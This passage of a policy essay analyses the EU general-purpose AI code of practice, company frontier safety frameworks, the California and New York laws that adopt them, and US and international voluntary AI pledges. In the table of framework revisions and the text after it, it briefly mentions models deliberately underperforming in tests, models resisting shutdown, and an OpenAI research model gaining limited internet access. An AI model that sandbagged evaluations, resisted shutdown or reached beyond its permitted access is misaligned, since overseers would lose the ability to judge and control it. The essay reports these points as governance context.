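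The obvious successor to the code is a harmonised standard. The process starts when the Commission formally asks the European standards bodies, usually CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, to develop one. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet made such a request for GPAI models.

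The Act also provides for common specifications, which the Commission writes itself and which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. They sound like a way around slow committees, but Article 41 makes the Commission go through these steps first:

1. The Commission requests a harmonised standard.
2. The standards bodies turn the request down, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or neglects fundamental rights.
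3. The Official Journal contains no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period.
4. The Commission may then adopt common specifications. It must repeal them once the Official Journal cites a standard on the same subject.

The Commission cannot bypass the standards bodies just because it expects them to be slow. It must first request a harmonised standard, and it can adopt common specifications only if the bodies fail to deliver an adequate one. Until it makes that request, neither replacement for the code can begin.

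Under Article 56(9), the Commission may impose "common rules" if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. This power gave companies a reason to cooperate during the drafting, since they might have liked the Commission's own rules even less. The Commission could use it now only if the AI Office declared inadequate a code that the Commission has approved and encouraged companies to sign.

### Whether the duty to request standards survives

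In July 2026, legislators amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification package that may have removed the Commission's duty to request standards for GPAI models. The old Article 40(2) required the Commission to issue requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the GPAI duties. Osborne Clarke found it unclear whether the amendment replaced this whole paragraph or only its first part.

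Article 1(17) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* adds a subparagraph to Article 40(2) of the AI Act and deletes nothing, so the duty to request standards for general-purpose AI still exists.

The Commission's duty under the AI Act to request standards for general-purpose AI models without undue delay is weak. The Commission could argue that the words "as applicable" let it decide when a request is needed, and nobody has defined how much delay is undue. As of October 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, it had not made a request. It requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so it can move early when it considers standards urgent.

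The added subparagraph also makes more work for the standards bodies, because it requires the Commission to request further texts that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product safety law together. Experts who might have written GPAI standards may be busy with these texts for years.

### The delays at CEN and CENELEC

A request for standards could be followed by long delays, as happened with the high-risk standards. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, then missed the August 2025 deadline in its updated request of June 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026, when the others were still in preparation.

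Part of the difficulty is that the committee couldn't borrow an existing text, as the PCAOB and the IASC had done to meet their deadlines. ISO and IEC had published an international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but according to the European Commission, its goals and definitions don't match what the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new one. The Commission had also asked for standards in ten areas at once, from cybersecurity to human oversight.

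Even a finished standard gives companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal.

Legislators postponed the law's high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. The rules for uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will now apply from 2 August 2028.

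To speed up standard-setting, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to allow publication straight after a successful first vote. Further proposals to speed up European standardisation followed in October 2026. Faster procedures would shorten the wait for general-purpose AI standards only once the Commission has requested them.

The first high-risk standard arrived three years and five months after the request. If the Commission requested GPAI standards in January 2027 and the first took as long, it would be ready in June 2030, when the code would be almost five years old. EN 13242, the standard for crushed stone, reached the Official Journal four years and eight months after its request. At that speed, companies would wait until September 2031. These estimates are rough, and the committee might be faster this time because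 it has learned from its first attempt.

The best argument for the code is that the GPAI duties took effect on time, while legislators had to delay the high-risk rules, which had no interim code, by at least a year. But the code's success also removes the pressure to write the standards meant to replace it. When the high-risk standards were late, companies complained and legislators had to act. The missing GPAI standards have caused no comparable trouble, because companies can use the code.

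### Signs that the code is hardening

The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (IPWatchdog, *EU Publishes Code of Practice*, 2025).

Fines apply to breaches of the Act, so a company that breaks only the code hasn't automatically committed an offence. But the Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, so anyone checking their compliance will start from the code's text. Under the definitions used here, that brings the code close to a de facto rule. The AI Office said that it would at first treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

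Companies also have to organise their paperwork around the code. Signatories with the most capable models write a "Safety and Security Framework" whose contents the code prescribes, and everyone who signs the Transparency chapter has a model documentation form to fill in. A company that refuses to sign but follows the Commission's suggestion of a gap analysis will also go through the code measure by measure. Once compliance staff have built their files this way, they have a reason to prefer a successor code with the same structure. This is the switching cost from the ten-firm example, though with so few companies involved, agreeing on a change can't be very hard.

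Another sign is that officials and lawyers interpret the code as they would a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by its digital department on 28 October 2026, examines only Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also uses the principle of *effet utile*, under which a judge prefers the reading that makes an EU rule effective.

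The report identifies four responsibilities that a company has to assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. It also includes a detailed checklist. The report isn't binding, and one report on one commitment is weak evidence of a trend. Still, its summary describes what the measures "require" of providers, even though the code is voluntary, and people seldom write a close legal reading of a document they expect to be short-lived.

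A lawyer might argue that the code is already part of EU law, as the Court of Justice ruled for harmonised standards in *James Elliott*. As with those standards, the Commission organised the drafting, and the code's legal effect depends on an assessment that the Commission published. But the code has much less legal effect than a harmonised standard, and no court has yet decided whether it is part of EU law.

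### Signs that it is staying soft

The clearest sign is that legislators changed Article 56(6). The original version let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" within the EU, a term the Act didn't define. On one reading, this would have fully hardened the code into binding law, because every provider would have had to show compliance by reference to it, whether or not it had signed.

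The 2026 amendment removed the power to formally approve codes. In recital 41, legislators reasoned that formal approval isn't strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and don't grant a presumption of conformity. They added that companies can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. The amendment ended a dispute over whether "approved", which remains in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), meant formal approval or an assessment of adequacy. It also moved the assessment from the AI Office and the Board to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

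The code is also easier to leave than a law, because signatories may withdraw at any time. The AI Office has promised to review the text at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. Companies will have to decide whether to sign each new version, and a stricter one could lose signatories, as the EU's disinformation code did. Regular reviews do not guarantee that the code will be temporary, however, since the IETF had compulsory reviews and stopped holding them.

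Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission has not yet requested standards because it wants to test the code first and base them on that experience. He warned that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030, and that new technology and changes in the law could make the standards less relevant by then.

There was a respectable reason to use a code before setting a standard. Methods for testing AI models are changing quickly, and a standard that fixed poor ones in 2025 would have been hard to correct. The code can serve as the trial run that the UK government wanted from its interim codes on online harms, but its enforcement had hardly been tested before August 2026.

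The test's weakness is that it has no end date, and the Commission decides when it has learned enough. The PCAOB was in the same position with its interim audit standards in 2003. The US government also judged whether ICANN was ready, and took 16 years longer than planned. Legislators set a date for the code but not for its successor, and the UK case suggests that the second date matters more.

The Commission increasingly treats the code as its answer on GPAI standards. In its guidance on standardisation, it describes the code and standards as similar instruments, and the Parliament's researchers note that it points to the code when GPAI standards come up. If that becomes a habit, the request for standards may never seem urgent.

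### A second code without a successor

A second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, followed in June 2026. It helps companies meet two duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, for example with a watermark, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks.

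The marking code isn't an interim code in the sense used here, because Article 50 doesn't provide for a successor. Following a harmonised standard couldn't give companies the presumption of conformity either, since Article 40 grants that presumption only for the high-risk requirements and the GPAI duties. The marking code can last as long as Article 50 does, unless the Commission finds it inadequate and writes common rules.

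| | Start year | Stated end condition | Planned length | Actual length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Code | 2025 | A harmonised standard | None | Almost 1 year 5 months so far | None yet |
| Code on marking AI-generated content | 2026 | None | None | About half a year so far | None yet |

### Whether the code goes too far

Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, noted that the code had been heatedly debated. Much of the industry thought its requirements were excessive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said even the final text imposed a "disproportionate burden", and Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the AI Act.

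Defenders of the code usually point out, correctly, that signing is voluntary and so the code adds no legal duties. In practice, though, a company that doesn't sign may still have to measure itself against the code. A better defense is that the statute is itself very demanding. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not a code exists, and without one they would have to guess what the AI Office considers enough. Twenty-six companies signed, which suggests they saw some value in knowing what the office expects.

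The Act requires companies to document how much energy their models consume, but the code seems to excuse them in some cases where data is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that this exemption violates the Act's binding text in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

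According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had told the complainant that it could only judge the code as a whole and couldn't amend it. He also wanted the Commission to approve the code by a formal act. The Ombudsman asked about this too when she opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. Less than five months later, legislators abolished the option of formal approval. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in October and encouraged the Commission to meet the AI Act's aims on energy data, according to her office's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

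Lagodinsky's complaint is the more worrying of the two for anyone who expects the code to last. A company can decline to sign the code if it finds it too strict, but if the code is too lenient on some point, signatories can follow it and feel safe, and the error may stay until the next review.

### Who answers for the text

No single body is clearly responsible for the code. The experts wrote it, the companies chose whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board assessed it, without a formal vote on the text. The experts agreed to keep details of the drafting confidential until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office gives permission, so outsiders can't easily find out who asked for which change.

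Defenders can say that the process was open by the standards of European rule-making. Hundreds of organisations commented on published drafts, and members of the European Parliament and national officials followed the work. But because no one could push through a text alone, no one has to defend a particular sentence in it.

The companies had better access than other participants to the experts drafting the code. The AI Office held special workshops where the companies met the experts, while other participants mostly had plenary meetings in which only a few could speak. The experts were free to meet anyone who asked. Article 56(3) of the AI Act gives some support to the difference, since it invites providers to participate in the drafting and other groups only to support it. Companies also know the technology best, and only they can sign the code. The experts didn't need consensus, and they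 adopted rules that many participants opposed.

The companies' strongest influence probably came from their freedom to refuse to sign. A code that no major company signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and the large providers had already threatened to refuse because of the second draft. The number of commitments fell from 18 to 12 after the third draft. This is weak evidence that the experts gave way, since they may simply have merged some commitments.

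Handing the subject to CEN and CENELEC wouldn't obviously fix these problems, because companies send experts to their committees too and outsiders can't easily follow the work. The European Ombudsman looked into this in a separate inquiry after a complaint in July 2025. She found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026), but her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, shows that she asked for a more open process.

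A harmonised standard would have one accountability advantage over the code. The Commission must decide whether to cite it in the Official Journal, and the Court of Justice has ruled that it can interpret such standards and that the public is entitled to read them.

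## Company safety frameworks, the laws that adopt them and the standards bodies

The EU code could call for a written safety framework partly because the leading AI companies already had one. In a frontier safety framework, an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large company that breaks its own framework.

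### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It consisted mainly of conditional promises. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. The company sorted these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels but left the higher levels largely undefined, because the models that would need them didn't exist yet.

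OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, under which it rated models from low to critical in four risk areas and ruled out releasing any model that still rated above medium after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

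The publication deadline worked fairly well. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI published a draft. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a framework by the end of that year. Twenty had signed the commitments by then, so eight had missed the deadline by ten months or more.

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws. Scholars of soft law describe governments planning a voluntary text as a first step towards law, but in this case one of the companies that the law would regulate did the planning.

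### How California made company promises enforceable

California's legislators first tried to regulate the most powerful AI models more directly, with a 2024 bill called SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The California State Assembly described the next attempt, SB 53, as much narrower and focused on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

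Legislators openly built on what companies were already doing. In the statute's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, they state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. But some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public, so the legislators made it compulsory. The law works like this:

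1. It applies in full to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that, with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.
2. The company writes a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft.
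3. It publishes the framework on its website and has to follow it.
4. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
5. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of the risk assessments that it carried out under the framework.
6. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

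If a company's framework promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, the company breaks the law by releasing an untested model. If it first rewrites the framework to promise those tests within 60 days after release, the early release is lawful, though the company must explain the change publicly. The statute sets no minimum standard for the tests, and a company could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining why it uses none.

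This is almost the reverse of what happened to the 1968 exposure limits, which OSHA copied into law and then could hardly change. California's law copies no numbers, so it can't become outdated in the same way, but a company can weaken its legal duties by editing its own document.

The $1 million penalty is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

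The law could also lead companies to promise less. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy, all of which it considered minor. In one case, it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. At the time, there was no penalty for breaking a framework. A company that disclosed the same lapse today would give the attorney general evidence of a violation. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made in good faith but not good-faith failures to follow the framework, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

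### New York copies the format

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That bill went further than California's because it would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, which the New York State Senate has published,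 replaces the original article with one that follows California's law almost word for word, including the finding about best practice. It also removes the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes the company's approach to ten topics | The same ten topics, "in detail" |
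| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Registration | None | A statement to the state every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Power to add duties | Legislature only | An office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting duties |

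The amendment also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that closer alignment with California may make it easier for companies to comply in several states. That is a network benefit like the one in the ten-firm example. Once one document satisfies two states, companies have a reason to resist a third state's different requirements, so the ten topics may last longer than anything companies write under them.

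New York could still go beyond rules on format. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced on 15 May, would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Another bill published by the Senate would require a yearly outside check on whether each large developer had followed its framework. If the first bill passed, officials would decide for the first time how good a framework has to be. They would have to consider industry best practices, so companies' current practices would probably shape the minimum standards.

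### What the companies changed

The frameworks never had a planned end date to outlast, so a better test of their persistence is whether the promises in them lasted. These are the main revisions by the first three companies to adopt such frameworks.

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Better tracking of its own compliance | Tests every six months instead of every three |
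| Google DeepMind 2, February 2025 | A recommended security level for each dangerous capability | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt them |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Nothing major |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | A watch list that includes models deliberately doing badly in tests | Persuasion no longer tracked; safeguards adjustable if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
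| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing major | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | Covers harmful manipulation and models that resist shutdown | Nothing major |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases | The promise to pause; some security measures became recommendations to the industry |
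| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | The trust that elects most of its board approves the outside reviewers | Nothing major |

OpenAI made further changes in 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, it introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

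Revisions have both tightened and loosened these commitments, but the strictest one was loosened most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause if it chooses.

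There is a reasonable defence of the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company had also discovered that one of the security levels it might eventually need was not yet possible for anyone, according to the research organisation RAND. A promise that a company can't keep gives the public little protection. But Anthropic made the promise so that it would hold when keeping it became expensive, and gave it up before then.

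All three companies now make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. It differs from the one the ten firms faced, because once all ten had moved to the better standard, none wanted to go back. If ten AI companies paused, each would gain by quietly restarting, so agreeing on a common date isn't enough. Somebody has to be able to punish a company that restarts, and under SB 53 the attorney general can do so only if the company's own framework forbids restarting.

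The promise not to release dangerous models has therefore stayed voluntary each time it could have become binding. The Seoul signatories made a version of it, but California's legislators adopted only the duty to publish and follow a framework, and New York's removed the equivalent ban from their law. Anthropic's rewrite is hard to reconcile with what the company signed in Seoul, though Anthropic could answer that each company sets its own thresholds.

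SB 53 doesn't seem to have caused the loosening. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards conditional months before Newsom signed the law. The person who led Anthropic's rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for it for about a year, so since early 2025. The law didn't prevent the loosening either. Anthropic has published at least nine versions of its policy, four in the 27 months before SB 53 took effect and five in the six months after, though some of the later ones only clarified wording.

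The law may have produced a second set of documents instead. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In a footnote to version 3.4 of the policy, it says it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense and handles California's definition (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) in separate documents. A company can then keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary document, separate from its enforceable ones.

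A court might not accept this division. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could easily describe the voluntary policy too. The company would also break the law if it made a materially misleading statement in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

So the law fixed the format, though only loosely, while the content kept changing. Every company must cover the ten topics but can reorganise its approach to them at will, as Anthropic did when it built its recommendations around arguments for safety instead of its numbered levels.

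### What the standards bodies write down

The first of California's ten topics is how a company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Legislators therefore left part of the missing content to other organisations, three of which matter most.

ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in 2017. National delegations write its standards, which include a vocabulary (2022), guidance on risk management (2023), the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), and requirements for the auditors who certify companies against it (2025). The committee drew mostly on ISO's existing standards rather than on AI companies' frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's older standards for quality and information security, and the risk guidance adapts ISO's general guidelines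 on risk. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for handling risk, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no threshold for specific dangers such as help with biological weapons.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before any company had a frontier safety framework. Congress had ordered it, and NIST developed it through public workshops and drafts, so it comes closest to being written from scratch. In November 2023 the government announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute's draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, from July 2024 and January 2025, recommend much the same steps as the company frameworks, such as setting thresholds and measuring risk before release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards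 and Innovation.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the third organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is an industry group, not a standards body in the sense used here, and it mostly writes down what its members do. During 2025 it published reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. A member could partly satisfy the first topic in SB 53 by citing best practices written by its own association, and no official would have to judge whether those practices were good.

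Anthropic's experience supports the worry some people have that standards bodies will adopt the companies' methods too early. The company found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. If an ISO committee had started writing a standard based on Anthropic's safety levels in September 2023, the default three-year track would have produced it in September 2026. By then Anthropic had already moved away from those levels in its recommendations to the industry.

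The argument for adopting company practice early is that it at least gives a standards committee material that somebody has tried. A committee with nothing to copy has to guess, which is partly why CEN and CENELEC were so slow with the high-risk AI standards. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards, including software filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and reported that the costs were reasonable. Some other companies now use similar filters.

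Both sides can be right about different practices. The IETF's old requirement of two independent working programs would be a useful test. The filters might pass it, because several companies have built them. The capability thresholds would fail, because the company that wrote the first ones couldn't always tell whether its models had crossed them. California's law already requires every large developer to define such thresholds. This requirement does limited harm while each company can revise its own thresholds, but an international standard that set numerical thresholds would be much harder to correct.

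### The American access framework

The federal government has produced a voluntary text that outsiders can't read. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, based on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

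The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. A few days later, Just Security wrote that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a scheme without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have stopped it.

The government turned out to have other ways to restrict model releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, an existing legal power, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

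Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He made the argument in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and again two months later in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which Lawfare published in October. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do. The government decides which models need attention and who gets them early. Every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request is hard to refuse. And because the rules are secret, a company can't show that officials treated it worse than a competitor.

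Writers with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

The argument is persuasive about the government's power but less so about the framework. Both interventions came before officials had finished the text, so they show what the administration was willing to do without it. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A licensing system also normally has criteria, an application and a way to appeal, and companies seem to have none of these. The framework is probably a de facto rule already, but outsiders haven't seen the text, so they can't compare the companies' conduct with it.

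The order also gives NIST a small role. Officials must consult it on the design, but it isn't among the bodies that advise on which models are covered. The framework is unlikely to lead to a published standard, because classified tests can't easily become one. The framework has no published end date, and the order doesn't mention a successor.

### What the federal bills would keep

A successor would probably have to come from Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the newsletter Transformer, lists three major proposals as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's framework duties could continue alongside any of them.

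The bills differ most in how they would affect voluntary arrangements. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would probably still decide most of what their frameworks contain. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, making the informal practice that Conner describes a legal requirement, presumably with published rules. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, the present mixture of company frameworks, state laws and secret federal rules would last until about December 2028.

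Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* discusses another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would add transparency duties, independent audits and security testing. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January.

The two state laws allow for a federal substitute, but only for their rules on incident reports, not those on frameworks. State officials may designate a federal law, or even a federal guidance document, whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, and a company can then follow those rules instead.

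### A new pledge in Paris

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.

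The Paris Call sets no publication deadline, which makes it weaker in that respect than the text signed in Seoul two and a half years earlier, whose deadline many companies met.

Some practitioners think such pledges harden anyway. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an account of "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually turn into shared tests, similar standards and market expectations that work like regulation. The paper's own data offer limited support for this. It examines 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. Most address the same subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are binding, and none of the jurisdictions studied outside the EU requires a model developer to carry out evaluations.

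| | Start year | Stated end condition | Planned length | Actual length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | 2023 | None | None | 3 years 2 months so far | Format absorbed into two state laws; the originals are still in use |
| Seoul commitments | 2024 | None | None | 2 years 6 months so far | Duty to publish absorbed into the same laws; the promise not to deploy was not |
| US access framework | 2026 | None published | None published | About 4 months so far | None yet |
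| Paris Call | 2026 | None | None | Less than a month so far | None yet |

Companies that signed the Paris Call gain no legal advantage from it, and no auditor, insurer or customer is known to require it. In that respect it is more like the American privacy bodies of around 2000, most of which faded within a decade, than the EU code. It would probably last longer if a legislature or a large public buyer began to refer to it.

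## Sunset clauses and other ways to keep a code temporary

The Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the EU's code for general-purpose AI models have no fixed end date. Whether their drafters should have set one depends on whether it is bad for a code to outlast its purpose.

### Whether persistence is a fault

People who have followed a code for ten years know what it requires and where it fails. Its successor is untested and could be worse. Companies also invest more when they expect a rule to last. Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) illustrates this with Social Security, the American state pension. If it expired every ten years, nobody could count on it for retirement, so it would fail whatever its merits. A company might hesitate to spend four years building a secure data centre to meet a code that expires in two.

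The case against letting an interim code become permanent is that few people would accept its drafting process for a lasting rule. A small group writes the code quickly, often with the companies that will have to follow it, and no legislature votes on it. Others put up with this because they expect a proper text to replace it.

Whether to keep a code or let it expire depends partly on whether there is evidence that it works. Half a billion websites had tried robots.txt before it became a standard, whereas OSHA itself calls many of its 1971 exposure limits inadequate. The decision also depends on who is harmed if the code is flawed. Website owners can block a crawler that ignores robots.txt, but factory workers can't choose the air they breathe at work. Experience with an old code also loses its value sooner when the technology changes quickly.

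A code that no legislature voted on is easier to fix than one with bad content. A legislature can hold hearings on an old code and adopt it unchanged, which should satisfy anyone who objected only to how it was made. The warning that a replacement would be worse is more convincing from customers or independent testers than from the companies that would have to pay to comply with the new code.

Scholars disagree about whether laws should be temporary or lasting by default. Gersen prefers temporary laws for newly recognised risks, because people tend to overestimate a danger that has just been in the news. Kysar answers that people also underestimate familiar dangers, such as lead, asbestos and cigarettes. She favours lasting laws as the default, though less strongly for emergencies and experiments. Most interim codes are emergency measures or experiments, so her case against expiry dates is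 weakest for them.

### A fixed expiry date

An expiry date mainly counters scarce attention, because officials can't simply forget the rule.

Most of Australia's federal regulations have sunset dates. Each one lapses on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of its registration, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025). Before then, the responsible agency is supposed to review it and decide whether to let it lapse, replace it or remake it.

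Texas does the same with whole agencies. State law sets a date on which an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the review before that vote. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, starts by asking whether the state still needs the agency. Its staff publish a report, the commission holds a public hearing, and the legislature decides. An agency that is not continued has up to a year to wind down.

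The US Congress puts end dates on many tax breaks and usually renews them in batches, so people call them "tax extenders". *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including "Tax Extenders")* (Sherlock, 2022) lists 20 renewal acts from 1988 to 2020.

| | Rules or reviews counted | Ended outright | Replaced or moved elsewhere | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian regulations listed for expiry, to May 2017 | 2,024 | 753 (37%) | 462 (23%) | 809 (40%) |
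| Texas sunset reviews since 1977 | 603 | 42 (7%) | 54 (9%) | 507 (84%) |
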